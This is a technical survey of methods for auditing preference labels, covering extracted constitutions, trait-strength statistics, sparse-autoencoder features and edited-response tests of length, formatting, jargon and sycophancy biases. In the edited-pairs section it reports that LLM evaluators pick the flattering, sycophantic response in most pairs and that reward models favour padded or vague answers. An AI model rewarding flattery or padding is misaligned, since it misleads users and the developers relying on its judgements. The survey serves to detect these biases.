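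These experiments used versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o from January and May 2024, which are now old. Clifford and colleagues reran the original algorithm with six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reproduced 64.5% of held-out human labels on average across AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, about one point less than their refined version, which rewrites weak principles. The average combines older and newer models, so it doesn't show how much the newer ones help.

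### When the auditing model shares the annotator's preferences

The constitution made GPT-4o slightly worse at reconstructing the original AlpacaEval labels. It matched 72.6% of them unaided and 68.5% with a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* attributes the drop to the model concentrating on a few short principles instead of using its finer judgement. An auditor who saw only the 68.5% might take it as support for the principles, even though the model matched more labels without them.

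When the labels come from an AI, the auditing model will usually share many of the annotator's preferences already. It may be the annotator itself, another model from the same developer, or a competitor's model trained towards similar ideas of a good answer. If the annotator audits its own labels, a constitution that says only "select the better response" could let it reproduce nearly all of them without explaining any. Reversed human labels were a favourable test for ICAI because the model disagreed with them.

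An extracted constitution should be judged by its gain over a baseline, such as the same model with no constitution. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) also uses an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats over dogs. On 500 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about harmlessness, the model reproduced 60.7% of labels with the original algorithm's constitution and 56.6% with the irrelevant one. More than half of the improvement over chance therefore came from something other than the extracted principles, presumably the model's existing tendency to choose the less harmful response.

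Votes on single principles suffer less from this problem when the principle is concrete, such as whether a response contains a numbered list, because the answer depends little on taste. If the principle is "Select the more helpful response" and the voting model calls whichever response it likes more helpful, the principle will have high coverage and high accuracy for any annotator with the same taste. The auditor will then learn only that the two models agree. Principles of this kind tend to look best on AI labels but deserve the least weight.

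Comparing two annotators gives more information than studying one alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI* compared two groups of people in PRISM, Group A, which had ranked Mistral-7b unusually high, and Group B, which had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The researchers extracted constitutions from 30 pairs in which Group A preferred Mistral and from 80 in which Group B rejected Llama. Group A's constitutions, which mostly favored concise answers, raised agreement with Group A's labels from 58% to 77% and lowered agreement with Group B's from 57% to 38%. The study had no separate test pairs. Because Mistral wrote every winning response in Group A's sample, the constitutions may also describe Mistral's style as much as the group's taste.

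An auditor can avoid that flaw by having two AI annotators label the same pairs. A principle that improves reconstruction of one annotator's labels and worsens it for the other's describes a difference between them, even if both share most of their preferences with the auditing model. The method can't easily recover a preference that all three share.

### Later variants

Much of the later work on the method tries to improve the candidate principles. When Henneking and Beger ran the original algorithm, it often proposed principles that fitted only one pair, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Later steps can discard such a principle but not reword it, and because the algorithm samples from each cluster at random, a narrow principle can displace a general one. In their first revision, they prompt the model for more general principles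 and take the candidate nearest the centre of each cluster.

Henneking and Beger's second revision groups the pairs before generating principles, so that the model sees three related pairs together and has to find a principle that fits them all. Timothy Kostolansky had already tried clustering first in an MIT thesis, also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI* and written at the same time as the paper discussed above. His attempt failed because the clusters followed the topics of the conversations rather than the preferences. Henneking and Beger instead cluster the difference between the two responses' embeddings, which should remove much of their shared topic. They do this separately for content, style and sentiment.

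The revisions clearly helped only on UltraFeedback, a dataset with numerical ratings, where they raised agreement from 71.2% to 73.8% and 76.2%. On 50 synthetic test pairs built from five of the original Constitutional AI principles, the baseline scored 92% and the revisions 94% and 93%, a difference of about one pair. On the harmlessness data, all three versions scored between 60.6% and 60.8%.

They also tried to measure directly how closely the extracted principles resembled the five they had planted, by asking a language model to rate the similarity from 1 to 10. The true constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, while the extracted ones scored 5.0 to 5.4 and the irrelevant one scored 2.2. These ratings can separate related lists from unrelated ones but not much more, so the extracted constitutions' high scores are weak evidence that they match the true one.

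*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) addresses a different weakness, that one pass over a pair yields too few explanations. It has a model debate each comparison as several personas, then derives principles from the competing reasons. A language model or a decision tree then makes the predictions. On two benchmarks of creative preferences, the method predicted better on average than the principle-based methods it was compared with. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions, but that is poor evidence about an annotator, since a constitution can read well without describing anyone's choices. More candidate reasons should still help an audit, because the filter can only select from the principles proposed.

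*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to write constitutions that represent what users want from AI. Such a constitution states what a model should do, so it can succeed without explaining past labels.

A flat list of principles is also poorly suited to preferences that depend on the request. Henneking and Beger concede that their method can't extract a rule such as annotators preferring long answers to coding questions and short answers elsewhere. In the ranking, these opposite preferences would partly cancel, and length could appear not to matter. An auditor can look for this by running the testing step separately on each type of prompt, though each test then has fewer pairs.

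### Use on AI-labelled data

Although ICAI accepts labels from any source, most published tests use human labels. The main exception is UltraFeedback, whose scores came from GPT-4. Henneking and Beger treated these scores as the preferences to be explained and kept only pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Their 76.2% result therefore covers only GPT-4's clearest choices, and close calls would probably be harder to reproduce. An irrelevant constitution reached 47% on the same data, so in this case the extracted principles carried information about the labels.

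The same experiment suggests an easy improvement when annotators score responses one at a time, as in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline. When Henneking and Beger gave the generating model both scores as well as the winner, agreement rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. The size of the score gap may help the model distinguish a decisive difference from an incidental one. An auditor with access to raw scores should keep them for this step.

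Xie and colleagues also extract criteria from UltraFeedback, and from a human-labelled dataset, but with a different procedure. A model proposes criteria for one pair, a judge applies them, and if the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again. The procedure then selects a varied subset by favouring criteria whose embeddings point in different directions. After about 70 pairs, it settles on roughly 60 criteria, which it arranges under five headings. With criteria learned this way, the model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, which tests how well judges pick the better response. This was 6.5 points higher than its score without them.

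That result shows that the criteria make a good judge, but not that GPT-4 used them to score UltraFeedback, because RewardBench2 measures agreement with its own answer key rather than with GPT-4. The selection step is also less suited to an audit than ICAI's. Each criterion has to explain the pair it came from, but dozens of others could do so equally well. The subset is then chosen for variety, without counting how many other labels each criterion predicts. For an audit, the coverage and accuracy that Xie and colleagues calculate on held-out pairs are more informative than the benchmark score.

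*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling et al., 2025) is the closest work to an audit of an AI annotator, though it deals with single texts. It extracts rules from LLM judges that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. A separate language model suggests concepts for and against each verdict. A tool called LIME then estimates which words in the prompt influenced the judge, and a verifier drops any concept those words don't support. In one example, the judge wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off fish. The explanation lists "cutting off heads" as the reason for the verdict and the culinary context as a reason against it. A final stage merges similar concepts from many prompts into general rules.

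For the safety model Granite Guardian, these rules reproduced between 71% and 98% of decisions, depending on the dataset. The highest figure comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where always choosing "harmful" might do nearly as well. The more important difference from ICAI is that LIME estimates a word's influence by changing the input and observing the judge's output, whereas ICAI's votes show only that a principle matches the labels. LIME's estimates are closer to causal evidence, but they can capture only concepts that particular words express, so they would miss a preference for longer answers.

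Henneking and Beger propose the direct application as future work, which is to have a model label a set of pairs, extract a constitution from its choices, and use it to look for the model's biases. Every step of this procedure already exists, but the auditing model is hard to choose. If it shares the annotator's biases, they may seem too natural for it to propose as explanations. The prompt that asks for bad traits helps. In the AlpacaEval experiment with the original labels, three of the six constitutions contained a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses, which few annotators would give as a reason for their choices.

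## Weighing traits and learned features against the labels

ICAI ranks principles by net gain, a count that grows with the dataset, and the wording of its principles changes from one run to the next. An auditor therefore can't easily use it to compare how strongly two annotators favour formatting. One way to get comparable numbers is to rate every pair on a fixed list of traits and measure how well each trait agrees with the labels. Another is to learn features from the responses, describe them in words, and estimate how much each one affects the annotator's choices.

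### Kappa and strength

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, extend the ICAI software to score a fixed list of 40 traits, such as "is more verbose", "has more structured formatting" and "agrees more with the user". For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges which response shows a trait more, or answers that both or neither do. The toolkit then compares these ratings with the labels, using Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

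$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad \text{strength}=\kappa\times\text{coverage}$$

Here $p_o$ is the trait's accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance. The trait rater sees the responses in random order, so chance is 50% and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one. A kappa of 1 means the response with more of the trait always wins, 0 means the trait is unrelated to the labels, and −1 means the response with more of the trait always loses.

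Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, a trait covers 6,000 of them, and the trait and the label agree on 4,200. Accuracy is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.4. Coverage is 0.6, so strength is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Strength also equals ICAI's net gain divided by the number of pairs, here (4,200 − 1,800)/10,000. Someone who picked the response with more of the trait wherever the trait applied, and guessed on the other pairs, would match 50% of the labels plus half the strength, or 62% here.

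Multiplying kappa by coverage keeps rare traits from ranking first. On 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, "is more offensive" had the highest kappa of any trait, 0.74, but it applied to only 70 pairs, so its strength was 0.005. Structured formatting applied to 7,082 pairs and had a strength of 0.17. An auditor should still read kappa separately, because a developer would want to know that people chose the more offensive response in about 61 of the 70 pairs, and that can't be seen from the strength alone.

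The usual formula estimates $p_e$ from how often each party picks the first or second response. This estimate is wrong for MultiPref, a dataset with labels from both people and a model, in which 77% of the labels favour the response stored second. The usual formula shrinks the strength of "is more concise" from −0.29 to −0.06. Findeis and colleagues fix $p_e$ at 0.5 because their trait rater never saw the stored order, and this is correct for the trait ratings.

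It does not remove position bias from the labels, though. The two strengths together imply that the more concise response appeared second in only about a fifth of the pairs. If the annotators saw the responses in the stored order and tended to pick the second, part of their apparent preference for long responses would be a preference for the second position. Labeling each pair in both orders would separate the two preferences.

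### People and GPT-4-Turbo on the same pairs

MultiPref is useful for an audit because people and an AI annotator labelled the same 10,000 response pairs. Each pair was judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 model. The table gives strengths from Findeis and colleagues for the five traits on which the annotators differed most. The percentages, calculated from strength and coverage, show how often annotators preferred the response with more of the trait, among the pairs that the trait covers.

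| Trait | Coverage | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More verbose | 96% | 0.30 to 0.32 (66–67%) | 0.37 (69%) | 0.38 (70%) |
| More structured formatting | 47% | 0.22 to 0.23 (73–74%) | 0.25 to 0.26 (77–78%) | 0.29 (81%) |
| More formal language | 37% | 0.10 to 0.11 (64–65%) | 0.12 to 0.13 (66–68%) | 0.17 (73%) |
| More concise | 66% | −0.26 to −0.27 (30%) | −0.31 to −0.32 (26–27%) | −0.32 (26%) |
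| More bold and italics | 31% | 0.15 to 0.16 (74–76%) | 0.16 to 0.17 (76–77%) | 0.21 (84%) |

All the annotators lean the same way on every trait, and GPT-4-Turbo's preferences are at least as strong as any other annotator's. It hardly differs from the non-experts on length, but the gaps are larger for formatting and formality. When one response had more bold and italic text, GPT-4-Turbo chose it 84% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for people.

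Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI annotators may follow simpler heuristics than people do, and non-experts simpler ones than experts. The numbers fit this explanation, but noise could explain part of the pattern. If an annotator accidentally picks the wrong response on 10% of pairs, and is equally likely to do so on any pair, every strength falls by 20%. Human labels are noisier than AI labels, so all the strengths measured for people should be lower, even if people follow the same rules as the model.

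Noise of this kind can't explain everything, because it would shrink all the strengths by the same proportion. The non-experts' strength for verbosity is 97% of GPT-4-Turbo's, but their strength for formal language is only 71% to 76% of it. GPT-4-Turbo therefore does seem to give more weight to formality and visible formatting than non-experts do. (For formality, some of the gap could also arise because another language model rated the trait, and the two models may share an idea of what counts as formal. Bold text leaves much less room for interpretation.)

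It is harder to tell whether GPT-4-Turbo's rule is simpler. Long answers tend to have more headings and bold text, so a single preference for thorough-looking answers would raise several of these strengths. A better test would use all the traits together to predict each annotator's held-out labels, then compare the accuracy with the maximum that the annotator's own consistency allows. If GPT-4-Turbo follows simpler rules than the experts, predictions of its labels should come closer to their maximum than predictions of the experts' labels do to theirs.

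### Errors in the trait ratings

Every strength depends on a language model's judgement of which response is more formal, more polite or more correct. To check these judgements, two of the paper's authors rated ten traits on 101 pairs without seeing the model's answers. When both they and Gemini 2.5 Flash considered a trait relevant, they picked the same response as the model 88% of the time on average. Agreement was 95% for verbosity and 89% for structured formatting, but only 64% for factual correctness. The raters and the model agreed less often on whether a trait applied, 80% on average and 59% for conciseness. This makes coverage less reliable than accuracy, and strength depends on both. The two raters agreed with each other about as often on average, 88% on the choice and 82% on whether a trait applied. But they picked the same response 90% of the time on factual correctness, so the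 64% agreement with the model points to a weakness in the model's ratings.

That weakness is a serious problem for an audit. If accurate answers also tend to be better formatted, and accuracy ratings are wrong a third of the time, much of the effect of accuracy will look like an effect of formatting.

Findeis and colleagues had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat the trait ratings on 4,971 comparisons between chat models. Changing the rater typically moved the difference between two model families on a trait by about 0.1, and in one case by 0.54. The strength of "uses more casual language" for GPT-5.1-Chat was 0.03 with the Gemini ratings and 0.63 with the Claude ratings. The raters agreed on direction in 95.5% of the results that were significant for both, so the sign of a strength is much more reliable than its size. The MultiPref comparison is less exposed to this problem because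 all the annotators share one set of trait ratings. But its gaps are only 0.06 to 0.08, so an auditor should still check them with a second rater.

Some traits can be measured without a rater. VibeCheck, an earlier tool for naming differences between models, found effects in the same direction as Feedback Forensics for eight of ten traits in the MultiPref experts' labels. It found almost no effect for the other two, verbosity and conciseness. An auditor can settle that disagreement by counting words, and can also count headings, list items and bold text.

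### Regression on named traits

Strength looks at one trait at a time, so it can credit a trait with the effect of another that goes along with it. Logistic regression estimates the traits' effects together:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\alpha+\sum_j \beta_j\,(f_{jA}-f_{jB})$$

Here $f_{jA}$ is the amount of trait $j$ in response A, $\beta_j$ is the weight on that trait, and $\alpha$ is any bias towards the response in the first slot. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each response's score written as a weighted sum of traits. Raising the difference in trait $j$ by one unit multiplies the odds of choosing A by $e^{\beta_j}$.

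Suppose an annotator picks the longer response 75% of the time and ignores lists. If one response in each pair contains a list, and that response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, it wins 65% of the time (0.8 × 75% plus 0.2 × 25%). This gives lists a kappa of 0.3, which looks like a clear preference. The regression compares pairs where the response with the list is longer, which it wins 75% of the time, with pairs where it is shorter, which it wins 25% of the time. If each trait difference is coded as +1 or −1, the only weights that fit both figures are 1.10 for length and zero for lists.

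The method needs enough pairs in which the traits don't appear together, such as pairs where the response with the list is the shorter one. If the response with the list were always longer, any split of the weight between lists and length would fit equally well. If it were longer in 98% of pairs, the estimates would depend on the other 2%. Regression also adjusts only for the traits that the auditor includes and measures well, so the weights show which traits predict the labels, not which ones cause them, unless the auditor backs them up with edited pairs in which only one trait differs.

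*DSArena* (2026), which compares language models as data-science agents, applies a related approach to current judges. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro vote on 500 pairs of reports that people have also compared. The study measures how often people and judges select reports with each feature, and the gaps between them. It separately examines pairs in which the judges agree that one report has better figures and the other is more correct. These pairs are especially informative because presentation and correctness favor different reports. But the judges themselves decide which report is more correct. If good figures make a report seem more correct to them, the pairs most affected by this bias will be left out of the subset.

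### Features learned from the responses

A fixed list can only measure traits that somebody thought of. WIMHF, a method from Movva and colleagues, instead starts by finding how the responses in a dataset tend to differ.

An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and WIMHF subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to summarise each difference with a few active features and to rebuild the original numbers from that summary. Leaving out constant terms, the calculation is

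$$\mathbf{e}_\Delta=\mathbf{e}_A-\mathbf{e}_B,\qquad \mathbf{z}=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{e}_\Delta),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}}_\Delta=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{e}}_\Delta$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{e}_\Delta$. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has 32 features, and the TopK step sets all but the largest to zero, leaving an average of four active per pair. With so few features, each must represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response refusing the request. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.

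None of this uses the labels, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in the right ways before paying for any annotation.

The features start out as unnamed numbers. To describe a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which that feature is especially strong and states what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. GPT-5 mini then tests each description on 300 other pairs, judging which response, if either, the description fits better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's actual values. WIMHF keeps the best description of each feature and drops the feature if that description's correlation isn't significant. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal components, the main directions in which the embeddings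 vary, only 4.9 passed.

A description can pass this test and still be inaccurate. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, and a correlation of that size accounts for only 11% of the variation in a feature. Part of the shortfall arises because GPT-5 mini's answers can take only three values. Even so, any effect on the labels is an effect of the learned feature, which the description may match only loosely. An auditor can check the description by treating it as a named trait and having a model rate every pair on it. Movva and colleagues do this for 12 features when they compare datasets.

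The last step is a logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count, $\ell_\Delta$, as a control:

$$P(A)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

WIMHF also reports each effect as a change in win rate with length held constant. On Chatbot Arena, for example, Markdown formatting raises a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. Each feature has its own regression, so the estimates don't adjust for the other features.

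### How much of the labels the features explain

Together, the features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets of human preferences. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random pair won by A above a random pair won by B, so guessing scores 0.5. A reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.766, so the readable features capture about two thirds of its improvement over chance. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses the same kind of autoencoder, similarly finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal that can be predicted from embeddings.

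The results varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena the features scored 0.700 against 0.716 for the reward model, while on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, they scored 0.587 against 0.789. One likely reason is that the features describe only the responses, and the same behaviour can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. For predictions on HH-RLHF based on the full embeddings, adding interactions between prompt and response raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

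Text embeddings are also unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, which is partly why Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers, such as mathematics and coding. An audit of an annotator that labels these questions would need to measure correctness separately, for example by running the code or checking the final answer.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to make the reward model's own preferences readable. They train an autoencoder on a language model's internal activations and build a reward model on top of it, so that every score is a weighted sum of features. Anyone can then read or change the weight on, say, a feature for ethical considerations. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time, while WIMHF has 32, of which four are active at a time.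 The larger number allows much finer distinctions but leaves far more descriptions to check. GPT-4o describes one feature with a positive weight as covering scientific calculations, programming and stories with a technical theme. The weights also describe a reward model, which only approximates the annotator whose labels it learned from.

### Reading the learned features

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower with length held constant, probably because annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice rather than because they didn't care about the environment. 75% of them identified as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a beginner asks for help building a website, and the losing response opens with the environmental impact of having one. A reward model could still learn from these labels to penalise sustainability everywhere,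 so the feature is useful for spotting a problem in the data even though it describes the annotators' values poorly.

Pooled labels can also hide disagreement. In the same dataset, responses in paragraphs rather than lists had a win rate 48 points lower, the largest effect found there. But when Movva and colleagues allowed the effect to differ between annotators, they estimated that 18% of people preferred paragraphs. Datasets that merge the judgements of several language models could hide similar disagreement. If the developer kept each model's labels, an auditor can fit the same regression with a separate effect for each model.

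Movva and colleagues also apply WIMHF to the preference data behind Tulu 3, a family of open language models. Of 19 features with usable descriptions, 15 predicted the labels. The figures below are changes in win rate with length held constant.

| Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |
| Direct, relevant answer | +41 | 7% |
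| Structured instructions, such as lists or steps | +27 | 23% |
| Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| No Markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |
| Refers to itself as an AI | −20 | 10% |
| Short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

The taste for structure and the dislike of minimal answers resemble GPT-4-Turbo's choices on MultiPref. But the study doesn't identify who or what labelled the Tulu 3 data, so the results can't be attributed to an AI annotator, or to any single annotator. The largest effect may have little to do with anyone's taste, because when only one response in a pair is fluent, a much weaker model may have written the other, and almost any annotator would reject it. Before drawing conclusions from a mixture like this, an auditor should trace where each part got its labels and analyse the parts separately.

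### Comparison with extracted principles

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with ICAI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. In separate regressions for each method, controlling for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features had significant effects, compared with 28 of ICAI's. With both methods' features in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. ICAI missed two of the clearest patterns on Chatbot Arena, the preferences for Markdown and for unsafe answers over refusals. It did find broad principles, such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity", but a voting model can apply these according to its own preferences.

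This is good evidence that WIMHF finds distinct patterns that ICAI overlooks, but counting significant features favors WIMHF because it favors methods that produce many narrow features that don't overlap. It also doesn't test which list better explains the annotators' choices. The result varied by dataset, too. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, eight of ICAI's features remained significant in the shared regression, compared with only four of WIMHF's.

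Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI on 1,000 MultiPref pairs with GPT-4o-mini, once with expert labels and once with non-expert labels. Most of the principles applied only to particular comparisons, and the model reproduced the labels no better with the constitutions than without them. The two runs shared no identically worded principle, so they could not be used to tell which group cared more about a given trait. The fixed list of 40 traits allowed that comparison, but ICAI was still useful because it proposed a trait the list had omitted, level of detail.

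### Which method to use

A fixed list is better when the auditor has a particular suspicion or wants to compare several annotators or several versions of one. The trait ratings don't depend on the labels, so the auditor can reuse them for every new annotator. The list also works on a dataset of a few thousand pairs, though detecting modest preferences requires the sample sizes calculated earlier.

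Learned features are more useful for a large dataset whose peculiarities nobody knows yet. They also help find biases that ICAI can miss because its auditing model may not suggest a bias it shares with the annotator. The autoencoder picks out recurring differences between responses, whether or not they would be good reasons to prefer one. A language model still writes the descriptions and could describe padding as thoroughness, but the feature and its effect will at least appear in the results. The method works less well on small datasets because fewer descriptions pass the fidelity test.

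With enough pairs, an auditor can combine the fixed list of traits with learned features. The autoencoder learns features from one part of the data, and the auditor adds their descriptions to the list. On the remaining pairs, software counts the traits it can, and a model from a different developer than the annotator's rates the rest. A single regression on those pairs, including word count and the best available measure of correctness, then shows which traits still predict the labels when the others are held constant. Only those traits justify making edited pairs.

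## Testing for length, formatting and tone biases with edited responses

GPT-4-Turbo's 70% preference for the more verbose response on MultiPref doesn't show that it rewards length itself, since longer responses are often more thorough.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, either. Norman and colleagues correlated the verdicts of 21 judges on MT-Bench with the difference in length between the two responses. The correlation did not exceed 0.011 for any judge, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They take this as a sign that length bias has become small, though they warn that they tried only one prompt and one measure. A judge's correlation could be zero because length doesn't affect its verdicts, or because it favors longer responses and the longer ones in the set happened to be worse. To distinguish these cases, an auditor needs responses that differ, as far as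 possible, only in length.

### Adjusting for length after the fact

AlpacaEval also serves as an automatic benchmark, in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, itself a version of GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an early statistical remedy for length bias, showed how easily verbosity could change the result. The baseline model beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise.

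They then fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general gap between model $m$ and baseline $b$. The middle term is the effect of length, where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses and sd is the standard deviation of their length difference. The tanh function flattens this effect, so extra words matter less as the length difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging the predictions estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of the same length.

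With this adjustment, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's model rankings and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression still attributes to length the effects of anything correlated with it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), people preferred concise GPT-4 answers to the baseline's only 10.8% of the time. The judge's raw win rate for these answers was 16.0%, and length control raised it to 35.2%. For answers GPT-4 wrote under a prompt to improve quality, the win rate was 66.7% from people, 70.2% from the judge, and 49.4% after length control. In both cases the adjustment moved the judge's win rate further from the human one. The concise answers presumably left out information people wanted, and the adjustment raised their score as if they had included it.

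The same paper proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. With this method, the judge's win rates came within about one percentage point of human win rates. It controls the judge's input instead of adjusting its verdicts afterwards. Edited pairs go further by controlling one feature of a single response.

### Five features and two measures

An edited pair is two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, such as padding. The auditor shows both versions to the AI annotator and to people. If the annotator picks the padded version far more often than people do, the gap can't be due to padded answers usually being better, because both versions are meant to have the same content.

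In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied this test to five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For the first three, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research and generated 22 more.

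GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed a pair, which three people judged by majority vote. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four features, while three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. The authors knew what the study was looking for, so their dislike of vague answers is weaker evidence about people in general.

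Let $M_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version of pair $i$ with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $H_i$ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are

$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|M_i-H_i\right|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. The target is the human skew, which may not be 50%, since people may have good reason to favour one version.

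The study tested four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same preference data, assembled by the company Skywork. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features.

- **Length.** The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, people 33.7%.
- **Structure.** The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Miscalibration was the lowest of the five, at about 15% in one passage of the paper and 12.6% in another.
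- **Jargon.** The reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time, people 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50%.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and miscalibration was again above 50%.
- **Sycophancy.** The reward models were slightly less fond of flattery than people were, but still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs.

The jargon result shows why both measures are useful. People rejected the jargon four times out of five, but the models' skew of 47.5% looks like indifference. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, they would disagree with people on 48.5% of pairs at these rates (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They disagreed more often than that, so the models showed no sign of recognising which technical answers people would accept.

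On length, by contrast, much of the gap comes from people's clear dislike of padding. A model that ignored length would pick the longer version half the time, which is still 16 points above the human rate and accounts for most of the 26-point gap. The rest comes from these reward models' mild preference for padding.

Disagreement among the raters also affects miscalibration. The study's agreement statistics imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. Raters choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the option to answer "tie" lowers that figure. Even a model with typical human preferences would therefore disagree with many of the majority labels on length. The human skew is more reliable, since 33.7% of 89 pairs is well below half.

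### The LLM evaluators

The same study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM evaluators. They are closer to an AI annotator than the reward models are, because they read both responses together and choose the better one or declare a tie. Their results differ enough from the reward models' results that one kind of model can't substitute for the other.

The evaluators differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models showed little bias toward sycophancy, so an audit that tested only them would have missed this problem.

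The reward models' biases also have a different origin, because the models learned from labels. In a sample of their training data, responses with a list won 65.5% of the time against responses without one. A reward model's bias may therefore come from its annotators, its own training or both, whereas showing an edited pair directly to the annotator tests only the annotator.

### When an edit changes more than one feature

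The method's main weakness is that language models rarely change just one thing. For the length edit, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which is nearly impossible. In their example, a short answer about the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. The longer version has more information and more jargon, and an annotator could prefer it for either reason. Their example of a vague answer puts its claims under headings, which adds structure.

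Double rewriting is meant to reduce this problem. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, introduced it after finding that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when they asked it to change something else. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant. A reward model scored one original at −7.6 and the rewrite at −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the two-point difference came entirely from the typos and not from the first letter.

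For a response $y$ that has the feature, the method therefore replaces the first comparison below with the second, where $R$ is the reward and $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite with the feature absent ($w=0$) or present ($w=1$):

$$R(y)-R(\text{Re}(y,0))\quad\longrightarrow\quad R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1))-R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

Both texts in the second comparison are rewrites, so the rewriter's usual side effects appear in both and cancel out. This also helps if an AI annotator prefers the rewriting model's style, because that preference applies to both versions.

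The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects are the same whether an edit adds or removes the feature, and that they add to the reward independently of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model that lengthens an answer tends to add facts and one that shortens it tends to remove them. This side effect doesn't cancel, so the 60.1% skew for length may include some preference for information.

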